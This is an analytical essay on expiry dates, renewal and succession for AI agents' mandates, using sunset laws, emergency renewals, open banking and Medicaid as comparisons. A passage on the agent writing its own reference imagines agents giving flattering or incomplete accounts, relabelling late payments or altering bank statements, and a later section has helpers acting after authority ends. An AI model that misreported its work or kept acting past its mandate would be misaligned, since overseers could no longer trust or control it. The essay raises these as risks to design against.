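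According to Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks*, the third task looks up the person's manager, finds every agent the person sponsors, and replaces the person with the manager as a sponsor. This requires the company's directory to list a manager. The mill's founder may have no manager, and the directory's entry for Tom's manager may be out of date.

Other Microsoft guidance supports the overview but warns that, without the workflows, a departing sponsor's agents "silently transfer" to the manager and keep their permissions, and nobody receives an alert. Even if the transfer works perfectly, it only changes who is listed as the sponsor. A company should test a sponsor's departure in its own system before relying on either description.

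The transfer would count as succession only if the new sponsor accepted the agent after seeing what it does. A company could end the mandate, say, 14 days after Tom leaves unless a named person accepts it. That person shouldn't inherit the 200 days left on Tom's last approval. Groups could still receive the notices, as long as one member signs the renewal and answers for it.

### The mandate after Joan's death

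Joan has no manager to take over her agent when she dies. The scheme could require the agent to wind up its work, let her executor take over under a new mandate, or let the agent continue under the old one.

The case for winding up the agent's work is that no living person has decided it should keep making commitments. Its purchases now affect the late bakery owner's heirs and creditors, who never chose the agent. But stopping it immediately could spoil stock, leave staff unpaid and cut off the bakery's power before anyone has authority to act. In many places, an executor needs a court's confirmation before banks will cooperate, and getting it can take weeks.

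An executor can judge new facts and has legal duties to the people affected, so there is a good argument for letting the executor keep a useful agent. The agent should have a new mandate, though, because its job has changed. Joan wanted her savings invested and her suppliers paid on time. Her executor has to preserve the estate and pay its debts in the order the law requires. If the executor just renewed Joan's instructions, the agent might pay the flour bill first because it arrived first, which could wrong other creditors if the estate can't pay everyone.

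If the agent continued under the old mandate after Joan's death, nobody could change her instructions once they stopped making sense. Continuing would avoid any gap, though, and it might be what Joan wanted. She may have trusted the agent more than her executor, and the bakery may be worth more as a running business. If she wants her plans to outlast her, she can instead put the bakery in a trust. The trustee, a living person with duties to the beneficiaries, could then give an agent a mandate and decide whether to renew it. The law also lets some authority survive death when the agent has its own interest in the property, but that exception doesn't cover Joan's software because it owns nothing.

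By default, Joan's mandate should end when the system receives reliable proof of her death, except for a short list of tasks that protect the estate until her executor can act. An unconfirmed report should only suspend new commitments, since anyone who wanted to disable her agent could send one. Her sister's right to renew should also end, because it rested on a durable power of attorney, which would have lasted through years of illness but ends at death.

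## Whether renewals are real decisions or rubber stamps

A living, competent person can still renew a mandate without thinking about it. The case for expiry depends on a deadline making somebody ask whether the authority should continue. US governments have put deadlines on state agencies, emergency powers and work permits, in some cases for about fifty years.

### Sunset reviews in the US states

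Colorado enacted the first state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982. By 1990, 12 of the 36 had stopped using their laws, according to McMurtry's *Federal Sunset Proposals* (2002), a report for the US Congress. Reviews took too much time and money, interest groups lobbied hard, few citizens took part, and fewer agencies closed than supporters had hoped. In 2002, McMurtry counted at least 18 states with active laws and at least 13 that had repealed, suspended or stopped using theirs. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that broad reviews have since become more popular again.

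Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, estimate that reviewing one board and acting on the result can take several hundred to several thousand hours. They also counted what happened after 505 reviews in 11 states. The table compares their count with the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's own, from *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, and with figures for South Carolina from the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

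| Where and when | Reviews | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 states, 2005–2014 | 505 | 104 | 21% |
| The same states without Ohio | 231 | 25 | 11% |
| Texas, since 1977 | 603 | 42 outright, and 54 whose work moved elsewhere | 16% |
| South Carolina, over 20 years | 117 | 2 | 2% |

Ohio raises the first figure because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In Alaska, Arizona and Connecticut, all 38 bodies under review survived. South Carolina's auditors recommended ending 15 programmes or agencies, but lawmakers ended only two minor ones. In 1998, they repealed the sunset programme because the reviews cost far more than the closures brought in.

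The Texas figure counts reviews, not agencies, and many agencies have been reviewed more than once. Some, such as river authorities, are reviewed but can't be abolished through the process, which lowers the share of reviews that end in abolition. The commission also seems to have reclassified some agencies. McMurtry quotes it as reporting 44 agencies abolished and 11 consolidated by 2001, and the number abolished outright could not otherwise have fallen to 42 since then.

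An abolished agency's work may also continue. In 2025, Texas lawmakers let the state's Lottery Commission expire and gave its functions to the licensing department, so Texans can still buy lottery tickets.

A review can lead to significant changes even when it doesn't close the body under review. In a small, unscientific sample of 15 reports, Baugus and Bose found that 12 ended in renewal, seven of them with significant changes. The Texas commission's reviews of 13 bodies for the 2025 session led to 100 changes in statute and 106 instructions to managers. A company that judged its renewals only by how many AI agents lost their mandates would miss similar changes, such as a lower spending limit.

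It is harder to say whether the changes were worth the cost. The Texas commission claims $17 in savings and extra revenue for every dollar it has received since 1985, but this figure relies on its own staff's forecasts. One 2025 change, to a prison rehabilitation programme, is expected to save over $147 million, more than the $135 million net total for the whole session. Baugus and Bose cite a dissertation in which Jonathan Waller found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

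Most of the closures came early. Daniels reports in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* that states had ended 271 bodies by 1982, after six years, and 325 by January 1989. The totals come from different surveys, but they suggest about 54 closures in the later period. Florida's legislature ended 90 agencies under its sunset law and created 104 new ones.

The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* offers two explanations for this kind of pattern. One is that the first reviews cleared a backlog of unneeded agencies, and the other is that the surviving agencies learned how to pass. The article also summarises a study that associates sunset laws with a 27% rise in economic output per person within ten years. It is hard to believe that reviewing agencies could have such a large effect, and the estimate shrinks considerably when the researchers leave out poorly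 matched states.

A company that starts setting expiry dates on its AI agents' permissions should expect to remove many permissions in the first round and fewer later. It can't tell from the drop alone whether the agents now hold only the permissions they need or their owners have learned what to write on the renewal form to get approval.

### Emergencies that presidents renew every year

Under the National Emergencies Act, a US national emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. The act thus sets a short term and requires a named person to act, features that many designs for AI agents lack. Yet Little (2025), writing for History.com, reports that around 40 emergencies were in force in January 2025. PolicyRisk, a less established source, put the number at about 43 in April 2026.

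The oldest US national emergency still in effect dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter declared it in response to the hostage crisis in Iran. Presidents have renewed it every year since, most recently in November 2025.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists what became of each emergency. Of the first 33, dating from 1979 to 14 September 2001, presidents revoked or terminated 22, sometimes because a new emergency replaced them. Nine were still in force through renewal as of June 2026, and one from 1980 was apparently neither continued nor terminated.

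Only one of the 33 emergencies is listed as having expired. It protected Russian property connected with uranium extracted from nuclear weapons, and it ended in June 2013, a year after Barack Obama had declared a new emergency with the same practical effect. Another emergency, declared over Iran in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. The deadline therefore ended almost nothing except an emergency that a president had already replaced. Emergencies that ended for good usually did so because a president revoked them, something presidents could have done without a deadline.

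The notices renewing the 1979 Iran emergency give some idea of how much thought goes into a renewal. Joe Biden issued the 2024 notice (Iran Watch, *Notice to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate*, 2024), and Donald Trump signed the next one (American Presidency Project, *Notice—Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, 2025). Both presidents gave the same reason in the same words, that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and work on agreements from 1981 is still going on. On the day he signed his notice, Trump also continued emergencies over weapons proliferation and over investment in certain Chinese companies, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025).

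Repeated wording doesn't prove that nobody thought about the renewal, because the reason may still hold. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, found that the 1979 emergency continued largely to provide a legal basis for settling who owned the Shah's disputed assets. That is a real purpose, but a very different one from responding to a hostage crisis. If Joan first authorized her agent to pay for an emergency oven repair and it now handles a warranty dispute, she might have good reason to keep it, but she should write it a different mandate.

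A president also has little to gain from letting an emergency lapse. Signing the notice takes a moment, while a lapse could release frozen property and bring complaints. Tom, who sponsors the mill's invoicing agent, has much the same incentives.

### What a renewal rate can show

The H-1B visa, a temporary US work permit for specialists, works much like a licence. An employer petitions for it, an official decides, and the employer must petition again to extend it. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, calculated from official data that in fiscal year 2015 officials refused about 6% of petitions for new employment and about 3% of petitions for people who already held the visa. By 2018, the rates had risen to about 24% and 12%.

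In October 2017, the immigration service had told its officers to stop deferring to earlier approvals when they considered extensions. That instruction may not explain the rise in refused renewals. Refusals of new petitions also rose fourfold, and those had no earlier approval to defer to, so officers had probably become stricter about all petitions. Even when refusals peaked, officers approved nearly nine in ten petitions for existing visa holders.

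A high renewal rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. Employers who expect a refusal may not file, and others fix their paperwork first. Suppose a company has 100 agents, 15 of them with stale mandates. In the weeks before the review, their sponsors retire eight of the 15 and correct five. The reviewer sees 92 mandates and finds and refuses the two that are still stale, for a renewal rate of 98%. At another company with the same 15 stale mandates, nobody prepares and the reviewer refuses two of the 100 at random, which also gives a renewal rate of 98%.

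The first company could see the difference by comparing the number of retirements and corrections in the month before each review with the number in an ordinary month. Either company could also test its reviewers by mixing in a few requests that should be rejected, such as one for an agent whose project has ended. A reviewer who approves eight out of ten of these is catching only a fifth of the problems. The test requests should carry no real permissions, in case somebody approves them.

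### What people do when silence no longer counts as consent

A streaming subscription has no deadline, so the service keeps charging a customer's card until the customer cancels, much as Joan's original mandate ran until she revoked it. An observer can't tell from the payments alone whether the customer still wants the service or has forgotten about it.

*Selling Subscriptions*, by the economists Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, uses payment card data on ten popular subscription services to separate real renewal decisions from rubber stamps. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the old number often stops working, so the customer has to decide whether to enter the new one and keep the subscription. Cancellations were sharply higher in the months when cards were replaced than at other times. A sudden change of taste is an unlikely explanation, because most cards are replaced for reasons unrelated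 to the service, such as an expiry date printed years earlier.

They then estimated that inattention raised revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service, compared with what fully attentive customers would have paid.

Some customers who wanted the service may have dropped it because they didn't bother to type in a number. The equivalent for a mandate would be an accidental lapse. Still, the study is better evidence for expiry than the emergencies are, because it compares the same kind of choice with and without the need to act. Its subscribers are also more like Joan than a president is, since they bear the consequences of their own inattention and nobody complains when they cancel.

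The study supports asking people to act, but it doesn't show that they think hard when asked. Joan's decision is also harder than a subscriber's, because she has to judge a few hundred payments and a set of powers over her savings, while a subscriber only has to know whether they still watch the programmes. The effect might also disappear if her agent could enter the new card number for her.

### Approving an action and renewing a mandate

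The most direct evidence on how people approve AI agents' actions comes from programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks permission by default before it runs commands or changes files. In a 2026 article on Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these prompts and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

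As with licences, the 93% approval rate may be high because most commands a coding agent proposes are fine. The rate also doesn't measure how long people looked at each prompt before clicking. That time would be better evidence of fatigue, as would whether people catch fewer bad commands late in the day than early on.

Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

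That may be sensible for a programmer sitting at the screen. But it relies on the person still watching, and Joan stopped reading her agent's reports after two months. The trend also suggests that people who have had good experiences with an agent will turn on automatic renewal if the system offers it.

A person asked to approve a command or a bill payment can inspect that one act, while renewing a mandate authorizes hundreds of future acts that nobody can list yet. If Joan had to approve everything her agent does, she would get about 630 prompts in a 63-day term, compared with one renewal request. She is less likely to tire of a single request, but a careless answer to it does more damage.

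Action prompts can also miss problems that only a renewal would reveal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems. Joan might reasonably approve 20 flour contracts one at a time and be appalled by the total. At renewal, she can review the total and consider whether she still wants to be in the flour business.

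### The agent writes its own reference

A manager who reviews a human bookkeeper can talk to colleagues and look at the books, but Joan relies mostly on her agent's own account of what it has done. Zhang and Zhang point out that an agent's test results, error rates and work history often come from the same session that would benefit from greater authority. Relying on them gives the agent partial control over its own privileges.

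Their fixed ceiling limits this problem during the term but not at renewal. Renewal is a new grant, so the user can set any ceiling, and Joan might raise it because of a flattering record.

The record can mislead Joan even if every line is true and the agent isn't trying to influence her. It might state that the agent made 630 transactions with no failed payments, but not that another mill would have charged 8% less, because nobody asked the agent to look. It may also leave out actions that the agent didn't log, or describe a late payment as "rescheduled". A language model asked for a short summary has to leave things out, and Joan can't see what it omitted.

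Some records come from parties other than the agent. The bank has its own list of payments, the mill has its invoices, and AgentBound's receipts carry the service's signature as well as the agent's. Joan should get these directly from their source, since an agent that downloads the bank statement for her could alter it or omit a page. She can use outside records to confirm what the agent did, but she has to decide for herself whether she still wants it done.

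Texas has a similar difficulty, because each agency under review writes a report on itself. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), the commission's own staff then evaluate the agency and collect comments from people it affects. These comments are confidential and don't go to the agency. Joan's accountant and suppliers could likewise tell her things about her agent that its log leaves out, as long as they don't use an inbox the agent reads.

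### Remedies for careless renewal

When Joan grants a mandate, she could decide what evidence she will need to renew it. In January, she might write that the agent keeps its power to sign contracts only if it has paid no more than 5% above the going rate for flour and she has had to correct no more than two payments. The agent then can't pick the measures that make it look best. Texas does something similar. Its Sunset Act lists the criteria for reviewing an agency, including whether the agency does anything the law doesn't authorise and how well it handles complaints.

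Criteria can be too rigid or too loose. The Center for Effective Government blames politics and rigid statutory criteria for unrealistic sunset proposals in South Carolina. Idaho has had the opposite problem in reviewing regulations. A study quoted by the Idaho Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group, found that lawmakers could fit any objection into their main criterion. An agent may also start to pursue the measures and do the job badly, for example by buying cheap flour that makes bad bread. Joan's list should therefore leave room for a question that she can't answer with a measure, such as the first one the Texas commission's staff ask, which is whether the agency is still needed.

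An independent evaluator can examine the agent's work more thoroughly than Joan can and has no reason to flatter it. But the evaluator's findings matter only if the decision-maker acts on them. Texas lawmakers have adopted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001, while South Carolina's lawmakers closed only two of the 15 bodies that the state's auditors wanted to close. Texas legislators hold 10 of the 12 seats on their commission, which may help explain the difference.

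Joan's accountant could evaluate her agent for a fee. A second AI system would be cheaper, but it would add little if it read only the agent's log, and it might miss the same problems if both ran on the same language model. Zhang and Zhang accept an evaluator as grounds for a tighter security limit only if someone other than the agent controls the evaluator. The agent's vendor would be a poor choice because it earns money when Joan renews.

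Joan can make a long log manageable by checking a random sample of it. Suppose 13 of the agent's 630 actions in a term were mistakes, about 2%. If she checks 50 actions at random, she has about a 66% chance of finding at least one mistake, and if she checks 100, about 90%. But if the agent made only one mistake, she would have an 8% chance of finding it in a sample of 50, and it might be a $5,000 contract with a fraudulent supplier. She should therefore check every large transaction and sample the rest. The bank or her accountant should draw the sample from the bank's records after the term ends, so that the agent can't know in advance which actions she will check.

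Samples are much less useful for finding a stale purpose, because each action can look correct to someone who doesn't know that Joan's plans have changed. Renewal from a blank page deals with this more directly. The system would give Joan an empty form to fill in with what she wants the agent to do, instead of last year's mandate with a button to approve it. Any permission she doesn't mention would end. McMurtry describes a similar zero-based review in a 1976 Senate bill, which would have required Congress to evaluate federal programmes afresh every four years.

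Starting from a blank page takes longer, and Joan might forget a permission she needs, such as paying the annual insurance bill. She could also paste in last year's text, as presidents seem to do with their notices on Iran. One compromise is to have her write the purpose and the spending limits from memory, then show her which existing permissions her answers would end. She would have to think about the renewal first, and would then catch the missing insurance bill.

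A rising renewal fee can discourage careless renewal. To keep a US patent in force, its owner must pay a standard fee of $2,150 three and a half years after the patent is granted, $4,040 after seven and a half years, and $8,280 after eleven and a half. Many owners let their patents lapse instead. A company could likewise charge the sponsor's department a rising fee for each agent it renews, which would give the sponsor a reason to drop agents that are no longer used.

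The fee would be a crude test, however. Suppose an agent is worth $300 a year to Tom's department, and the fee is $100 at the first renewal and doubles at each one after that. Tom would drop the agent at the third renewal, when the fee reached $400, even if its mandate was still right. An agent with a stale mandate that earned the department $10,000 a year would survive for years. Fees work better against forgotten agents than against profitable ones that have drifted from their purpose. They make little sense for Joan, who already bears the consequences of her agent's mistakes. An agent with spending power must also be prevented from paying its own fee.

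The remaining remedy is to hold fewer reviews and put more work into each. Texas reviews an average of 22 agencies every two years, most of them on a 12-year cycle, and the reviews often lead to changes in the agencies. Idaho's regulations expire every year, and lawmakers extend them "more or less automatically", according to the same study, which adds that officials may have issued more temporary rules to avoid the burden of review. These systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of frequency. But McMurtry also cites a 1992 survey in which the states most satisfied with their sunset laws had shifted their reviews from licensing boards to major agencies and provided enough staff to do them thoroughly.

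If a company renews 200 agents every month and each renewal takes ten minutes, the renewals take 400 hours a year. In the same time, the company could give every agent two one-hour reviews a year. An hour is long enough to check a sample, call a supplier and ask the people who use the agent whether they still need it. The company could also spend most of the hours on agents that can move money or sign contracts.

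Longer gaps between reviews also leave stale mandates in force for longer, as the term-length formula showed, so the attention saved has to outweigh that drawback. Joan could limit the drawback with a short reconfirmation halfway through the term. She would only need to say whether anything has changed in her plans, her business or her health, which she could do without looking at the log.

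## Accidental lapses and the winding down of expired mandates

Each renewal or reconfirmation requirement adds a deadline that users can miss. If a user misses one because they are in hospital, their agent loses its authority even though they want it to continue. Until 2022, UK customers who used open banking to give outside apps access to their bank accounts faced such a deadline every 90 days.

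### A 90-day deadline in open banking

A customer who wanted an accounting app to keep reading their transactions had to pass their bank's full security check every 90 days, or the app lost access. A bakery with accounts at four banks had to pass a separate check at each one.

App providers told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates these services, that the rule was driving customers away. The FCA's *Changes to the SCA-RTS and to the guidance* (2021) reports that one provider lost over 40% of its customers, although almost all of them were satisfied. A trade association said that around 20–40% of customers were lost at the 90-day mark, according to Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3 month re-authentication requirement*.

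These figures came from companies that wanted the rule changed, and they don't separate customers who forgot from customers who had lost interest. The FCA's *Regulator Assessment* (2021) acknowledges that the regulator had no data to predict how far a new rule would reduce the losses. But even the lowest figure would be a serious problem for AI agents. If 20% of mandates lapsed at each 90-day renewal, only 41% would survive four renewals. If 40% lapsed each time, only 13% would. Real losses would probably slow after the first renewal, because the remaining customers are the ones who respond to renewal requests.

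A lapse can also harm customers without their noticing, because an app that has lost access may keep showing old figures. One provider told the FCA that decisions based on outdated data could leave three quarters of the businesses using its service at risk of running short of cash.

The old rule used one check to establish both who the customer was and whether they still wanted the app. The FCA's final rules of November 2021 separated the two. Customers prove their identity to the bank when they first connect an app, and the app then asks them every 90 days whether to continue. If they don't answer, it must disconnect and stop collecting data. Only three of the 90 responses to the FCA opposed ending the repeated security check. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which represents consumers to the regulator, thought some friction was desirable but accepted that a check on every account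 every 90 days might be too cumbersome.

Silence therefore still ends the app's access, but customers need much less effort to keep it.

The change took effect on 26 March 2022, and the FCA encouraged banks to adopt it widely by 30 September. Open Banking's *New SCA (Art 10A and Art 36(6)) changes* warned that some customers would have to keep repeating the security check until their bank was ready. In its impact report, Open Banking (2023) estimated that the share of digitally active customers using these services rose from 9–10% in March 2022 to 10–11% in September, then stayed flat through December. The share had grown faster in the year before the change, from about 6% to 9.5%.

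That slowdown doesn't show that the new rule failed. The estimate includes people who use open banking only to make payments, which the 90-day rule for data didn't cover. It also doesn't compare how many customers dropped out at day 90 before and after the change, which would settle the question.

Joan could use the FCA's lighter question for a reconfirmation halfway through the term, with one screen covering all her accounts. It would be too weak for a full renewal because Joan's agent can spend her savings, while the FCA dropped the repeated identity check for apps that only read data, where it saw little risk. The UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation consultation* asks whether the rules on consent and authentication need updating for payments by AI agents.

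### Who misses the deadline

The largest recent example of missed renewals is Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. States kept people enrolled during the pandemic and resumed renewals in spring 2023. By September 2024, more than 25 million people had lost coverage. KFF, a health policy research group, classed 69% of these terminations as procedural, meaning the state ended coverage because of a missing form or similar failure, without finding the person ineligible.

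Some of those people had found insurance through a job and had no reason to return the form, so fewer than 69% of the lapses were accidental. But in a KFF survey in early 2024, nearly half of the adults who had lost Medicaid said they were already back on it.

A missed renewal deadline may hurt someone other than the person who missed it. In 2022, the US health department forecast that 15 million people would lose health coverage, 6.8 million of whom would still be eligible. Nearly three quarters of the children expected to lose coverage would still qualify. Their insurance depended on a parent opening the right letter, as the wages of Joan's staff might depend on her answering a renewal notice.

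Timing also affects whether people renew. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) studied US households renewing food assistance. An agency had assigned their interview dates effectively at random within the month, but the deadline was always the end of the month. Households with interviews scheduled near the end had less time to reschedule a missed interview or send a missing document, and were about 20% less likely to renew than those with interviews near the start. The study found no sign that later dates mainly removed the households that needed help least.

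Because the dates were random, this is much stronger evidence than the complaints from app providers. It suggests that a renewal system should leave time for a second attempt. The five days in Cyber Daily's trial would be too short for Joan if she spent a week in hospital. A notice three weeks before the deadline, with a copy to her sister after ten days without an answer, would give her a better chance. People are more likely to miss a notice when they are ill, bereaved or moving house, which is also when they most need someone else to pay the bills.

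### The first day without authority

Suppose Joan's mandate expires at midnight on a Thursday while she is recovering from surgery. She would have renewed it.

The agent's access to Joan's bank ends at midnight. A helper that it started on Wednesday to negotiate with mills is still running on the vendor's server, with a one-hour credential issued at 11.30 p.m. Unless the mills' ordering systems check Joan's mandate as well as the credential, the helper can keep placing orders until 12.30 a.m.

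The stock market opens at 9.30 a.m. On Thursday the agent sold $10,000 of one fund and planned to buy another when the money arrived. The money is now in Joan's account, and nothing will place the second order. If the new fund rises 1% before she returns, she misses a $100 gain. An investment bought with borrowed money would be more dangerous to abandon, because its losses could grow every hour.

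The mill returns a signed flour contract at 11 a.m. If the agent's email on Thursday was a firm offer, Joan may now owe for twelve months of flour, since the end of an agent's authority doesn't by itself withdraw an offer it has already made. If the email only invited the mill to sign first, the contract still needs a signature that the agent can no longer give. Joan could avoid the problem by requiring every offer to close before the mandate does. (A contract that she wants to outlast the mandate raises different questions.)

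The $640 electricity bill is due at 5 p.m. Missing it will probably cost her only a late fee, because power companies rarely disconnect a customer after one day. A missed insurance premium could be worse if it left the bakery without cover.

Other problems take longer to appear. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an opinion piece from a company that sells compliance software, gives the example of an agent that keeps a customer record current for another system to read every Monday. After the agent is retired, that system sends out a quote based on a record nobody has updated in weeks. Joan's agent might have been updating the prices in her online shop without anyone listing this as one of its tasks.

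### Four ways to handle the expiry

| Response | What happens on Friday | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | The agent does nothing more | Unpaid bills and half-finished transactions cause losses |
| Grace period | The agent keeps all its powers for, say, 14 days | A mandate that Joan wanted to end continues |
| Caretaker mode | The agent pays existing bills and withdraws open offers, but makes no new commitments | Its definition of preserving assets may be too broad, or the mode may never end |
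| Transfer to a human | Joan's sister receives a list of unfinished work | She may be unavailable or have no authority at the bank |

An immediate stop is the right response if the agent has been misbehaving, and tolerable when a day's delay does little harm. Medicaid reduces the harm from its own stops by making them easy to reverse. People who lose coverage for a missing form can generally return the form within 90 days without filing a new application. Joan could likewise restore a lapsed mandate by completing the old renewal, although she would first need to address any changes since the lapse.

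A grace period reduces the harm from accidental lapses but prolongs stale mandates. In the earlier example, a 5% risk of a $4,000 lapse added $200 to the expected cost of each renewal. Suppose a 14-day grace period prevents three quarters of that cost, saving $150. A 63-day mandate has about a 12% chance of going stale by its end date, and if Joan then lets it lapse on purpose, the extra 14 days cost her $700. That is an expected cost of about $84, so the grace period saves her a net $66 or so per renewal.

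Joan could improve on this with a button that ends the mandate at once, so that only unanswered notices lead to a grace period. But people learn to treat the end of the grace period as the real deadline. If she always renewed on day 13 of it, she would have a longer term but no protection if a bad week delayed her.

Caretaker mode would save less, because the agent couldn't buy flour or finish the fund switch, but it would also do less damage if the mandate were stale. If it saved $100 per renewal and a stale mandate did only $5 of harm a day, Joan would gain about $92. The figures are invented, but caretaker mode is better whenever a few predictable bills cause most of the harm from a lapse and new commitments cause most of the harm from a stale mandate, which seems likely for a small business.

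Caretaker authority has to come from Joan, who would grant it with the main mandate as a narrower set of powers with a later end date. It might let the agent pay bills from companies it has already paid, up to last year's amounts and $2,000 in total, and cancel orders that haven't gone through. An instruction such as "Preserve my assets" would be too vague, because an agent could cite it to sell a falling fund or sign a cheap flour contract before prices rose. The powers should end after a fixed period, such as 14 days, and the agent shouldn't be able to renew them.

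Someone other than the agent could be the caretaker. For example, Joan's bank could pay a fixed list of bills by direct debit, which would work even if she had let the mandate expire because she no longer trusted the agent.

A person can deal with what the list doesn't cover. Help Net Security recommends finding an agent's unfinished work before shutdown and sorting it by whether someone can undo it. Joan's sister could leave a draft email for later but would need to see the flour contract that morning. Her list should give the deadline for each item and go out before the mandate expires, because if it arrived on Friday evening, she would learn about the contract seven hours after the mill signed it.

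For Joan, the best arrangement is probably to stop all new commitments at midnight, let a caretaker pay essential bills for two weeks, and send her sister the list in advance.

### Expiry along a chain of delegation

Joan gave authority to the agent, which passed it to the helper on the vendor's server. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines what a system must store about such a chain to decide correctly after a link ends.

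In the paper's main example, one agent manages another, which schedules an authorised data export. The organisation then revokes the managing agent's grant. If the export depended entirely on that grant, the system must refuse to run the export. If the organisation had also given the exporting agent its own grant, the export may go ahead.

The same test works for an expiry. Suppose Joan's helper has scheduled an export of the year's transactions to her accountant for 9 a.m. on Friday. If only the agent authorised the helper, the helper's right to send the file ended at midnight. If Joan separately authorised the helper to make the export, and that permission still stands, her accountant should get the file. The helper had permission on Thursday in both cases, so the system needs to record who granted each permission as well as who could do what.

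Choi and colleagues prove that different histories can give everyone the same access today and still require different decisions after some future change. The number of such histories grows very quickly, reaching at least 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, with one owner and ten agents. The record that distinguishes them needs only about 100 yes-or-no entries for each kind of permission, one for each possible grant from one party to another. Because this record takes almost no storage, a company that can't tell what should survive an expiry has usually failed to keep it.

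They also tested language models on pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. Four models that saw only a short extract of the events got both answers right in 0–2 of 16 pairs. When the system also supplied the correct decision from a trusted source, the models got both right in 15 or 16. The extracts could leave out the facts that distinguished the two cases, so the low scores are stronger evidence of missing information than of poor reasoning. A gate outside Joan's helper should check the record each time, so that the helper doesn't have to work out from its own notes whether it may send the export.

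Systems also differ in what they do with a helper's grant after the grant above it ends. A "cascading" rule deletes the helper's grant, while a "persistent" rule keeps it on file, where it can become active again if the agent regains its authority. Persistence is convenient after an accidental lapse, because everything works again once Joan renews on Monday. But it could revive a helper from months ago that she has forgotten. Deletion is safer, provided the system shows her the deleted grants so she can restore the ones she wants.

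Help Net Security suggests checking that a shutdown has worked by comparing the time the agent's identity ended with the time of the last action taken under it. If Joan's mandate ended at midnight and the helper ordered flour at 12.22, the shutdown failed. The check could miss a helper that shares a credential with other software, because nobody could tell which of them had acted.

Joan's record also cannot by itself stop agents run by other companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that span several organisations, none of which can control all the agents. The vendor can stop the helpers on its own servers, but if the agent hired a price-comparison agent from another company, that company would have to check Joan's record or hear from her.

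### Surveillance powers that can outlast their law

The record in *ResidualAuth* doesn't let a new grant last longer than the grant it depends on, but US surveillance law allows this. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress gave an expiry date, lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The agencies work under certifications that last up to a year and need approval from a special court. Under a transition rule, a certification in force when the section expires continues until its own end date.

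Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was due to expire on 19 April 2024. Earlier that month, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved certifications that ran until April 2025, so collection could have continued for almost a year after the section expired. The Senate passed a two-year extension shortly after midnight on 20 April, when the section had technically lapsed but the certifications were still in force.

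The transition rule works as a very long grace period. It protected the programme from an accidental lapse, but it also gave Congress less reason to decide on time. If Joan's agent could issue a one-year permission to a helper on the last day of a 63-day mandate, some of her authority could remain in use for up to 428 days after the mandate began. Ending every helper's authority when the mandate ends prevents this. The only exception should be the caretaker powers she has approved herself.

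### Outsiders who don't know

Even if all the agent's credentials expire at midnight, the mill may still believe that the agent acts for Joan. Wee explains that, under section 3.11 of the Restatement, the agent's apparent authority lasts until the mill can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised.

English courts take the same approach under the name "ostensible authority". In *AMB Generali v SEB Trygg* (2005), the Court of Appeal reasoned that a principal who has made a representation to an outsider can't withdraw it through a change the outsider never hears about. The court had already found actual authority, so its decision didn't depend on this point.

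In English law, the representation of authority has to come from the principal, so an agent can't create authority by claiming to have it. But Wee points out that a business may make that representation by keeping the agent's account and ordering channel open. If the agent's address at Joan's bakery still accepts email on Friday, the mill has some reason to think nothing has changed. DeMott suggests that apparent authority might apply to software such as Joan's agent.

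Joan can tell the mill the end date at the outset, but that notice becomes less effective if she later renews the mandate without telling the mill. After five unannounced renewals, the mill could reasonably assume a sixth. She should notify the mill each time she renews, and close the ordering channel or add an automatic reply when the mandate ends.

Notice is harder when the principal dies, because the principal is the one who should give it. The Michigan Legislature's *Principal and Agent Relationship* (1943) is a wartime statute for people serving with US forces overseas. If a principal dies and the agent carries on in good faith without knowing, the agent's acts bind the heirs. An agent's affidavit that they did not know of the death is conclusive proof unless there is fraud. A report that the principal is missing in action doesn't count as notice of death.

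The statute does not override an end date written into the power of attorney, so a soldier could protect outsiders from the effects of an unreported death and still limit how long the agent could act.

An affidavit from an AI agent would be worth little, because the agent doesn't risk prosecution for lying as a human would. It is also hard to say whether the software knew of Joan's death if a message about it had reached an inbox it monitored, but it hadn't connected the message with its mandate. A log of when the system received each notice would be better evidence, as long as someone other than the agent kept it.

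A public register could let outsiders check whether an agent's mandate is still in force. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose one that ties each AI agent to an identified legal person and has software check the relevant legal terms whenever the agent acts. Before signing, the mill could look up Joan's agent and see that the mandate had ended. The proposal has no basis in legislation yet and has not been tested empirically. The mill would also need a reason to look, such as a law under which an entry in the register counts as notice to everyone. To protect Joan's privacy, the register could show only whether the agent may sign this contract today, without revealing that she has missed a renewal.

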